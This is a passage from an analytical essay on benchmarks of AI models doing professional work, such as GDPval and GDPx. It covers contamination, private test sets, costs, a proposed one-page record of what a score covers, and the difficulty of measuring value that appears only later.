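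The evidence that this has happened to work benchmarks is circumstantial. On GDPval-AA, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with the best Claude model and 123 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the newer GDPx, Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of Kimi, and its score of 10.9% is the highest for any developer other than Anthropic and OpenAI. The reversal could mean that Moonshot trained for GDPval's tasks, which have been public since 2025, or that Kimi is good at ordinary office documents and weak at chip design.

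New tasks of the same kind would help to separate these explanations. *Joules-to-GDP* introduces 83 tasks with source material from 2026, but they cover 36 occupations that aren't in GDPval, and they typically have six reference files where GDPval tasks have one. If a model did worse on them, the cause could be the new occupations or the extra reading, rather than the model being less familiar with the tasks. The paper's results use only the old tasks.

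Secret tasks reduce the problem. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40%, to make the index harder to game. But outsiders can't inspect those tests for the faults that Hua and colleagues found. And when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives the questions during the test, so secrecy partly depends on trusting the developer not to use them.

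### What more money would buy

Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost over $500,000, while their own synthetic tests cost under $1,000. Professional labour explains much of the gap. At median wages, just doing GDPval's 1,320 tasks once would cost about $517,000.

The cheaper tests leave out finished products and are also somewhat less accurate. Wan and colleagues compared results from synthetic requests with results from real users' requests for 20 work activities, and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. Synthetic requests alone would therefore give a roughly similar ranking of models, with some in the wrong order. *AutomationBench* (2026), another synthetic benchmark, warns that some of its tasks may be unrealistic or impossible, and that there are too many to check by hand in a reasonable time. A low score on such a test may partly reflect tasks that nobody could do.

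Making a test more realistic quickly raises its cost. The WorkWorlds study cost about $18,000 for eight tasks, including $13,000 for experts. At that rate, experts for 220 tasks would cost about $360,000, though later tasks should be cheaper once the company exists.

Enough money could overcome several of these difficulties. Benchmark makers could regularly write new tasks and publish the old ones, as examination boards do each year with their papers. At GDPval's estimated cost per task, 220 new secret tasks would cost at least $83,000, and having experts grade ten models on them would add about $940,000. Doing this every quarter would cost roughly $4 million a year, which a leading developer or a group of large firms could afford. It would limit training on the answers, remove the need for model judges and let outsiders audit each set after use, though developers could still train for the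 general style of the tasks.

However, spending more money can't settle which tasks deserve the most weight. GDPval, JobBench and GDPx weight tasks differently because their designers want to know different things, and more data would not change that. One company's files also can't substitute for another's. Building ten companies for a test would show how much scores vary between them, but a firm would still have to judge which one it resembles.

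### Stating what a score covers

Hua and colleagues propose a cheaper improvement, a one-page record for each benchmark with four entries:

- **Represented activity:** the kind of work the task stands for, chosen from a list of 18 such as analysis, record-keeping or advising.
- **Tested setting:** the materials, tools and role the model gets, and the point in the work at which it starts.
- **Required work product:** what the model must leave for the next person or system, including any sources they need to check it.
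- **Evaluated result:** the part of that product which the grader actually checks.

The designer then compares the last two entries. If the grader doesn't check something that the instructions or the benchmark's claims require, that is an evaluation gap, and the designer should add a check or claim less. If the unchecked requirement comes only from how such work is used in practice, it marks a scope boundary, and the score is valid only within that boundary.

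One GDPval task, for example, is to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving an applicant a federal grant. The instructions require the tool to suit every type of applicant, but the public rubric has a gap because it doesn't check this. A real agency would also have to approve and archive the tool, but those steps aren't in the task description, so they are outside its scope.

The record would help a buyer see that a pass on the users task means only that the file arrived, not that the right users arrived. It doesn't show whether the score predicts performance at work, and Hua and colleagues have not yet tested whether designers who fill it in build better benchmarks. Filling it in also takes judgement. When a second author independently completed the entries for three benchmarks, the two versions agreed fully on 7 of 12 entries and partly on the other five.

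### Value that appears later

Some of the value of work depends on what happens after a grader has finished. A letter refusing a disputed insurance claim may satisfy every expert and still lead to a lawsuit a year later. A colleague may spend an hour verifying a correct figure that came without a source. Even in the long projects that AA-Briefcase simulates, no real client acts on the results.

A test could capture some of the effect on colleagues by timing a second professional who has to use the model's output for the next step. This would roughly double the experts' work, so the main obstacle is cost.

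A test that waits for the consequences of work can give results too late, because models change faster than many consequences appear. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A firm that began a six-month study of Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would get the results in March 2027, about four months after Fable 5.2 came out. Patwardhan and colleagues favor testing abilities directly partly because figures on adoption and growth arrive late.

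Researchers could follow the work of older models for a year, see which quick tests had predicted its value, and use those tests for new models. This would provide evidence that the tests predict the value of work, but the evidence would always come from models that firms had stopped buying. It would mislead researchers if newer models failed in different ways, or if developers had since begun to train for those tests.
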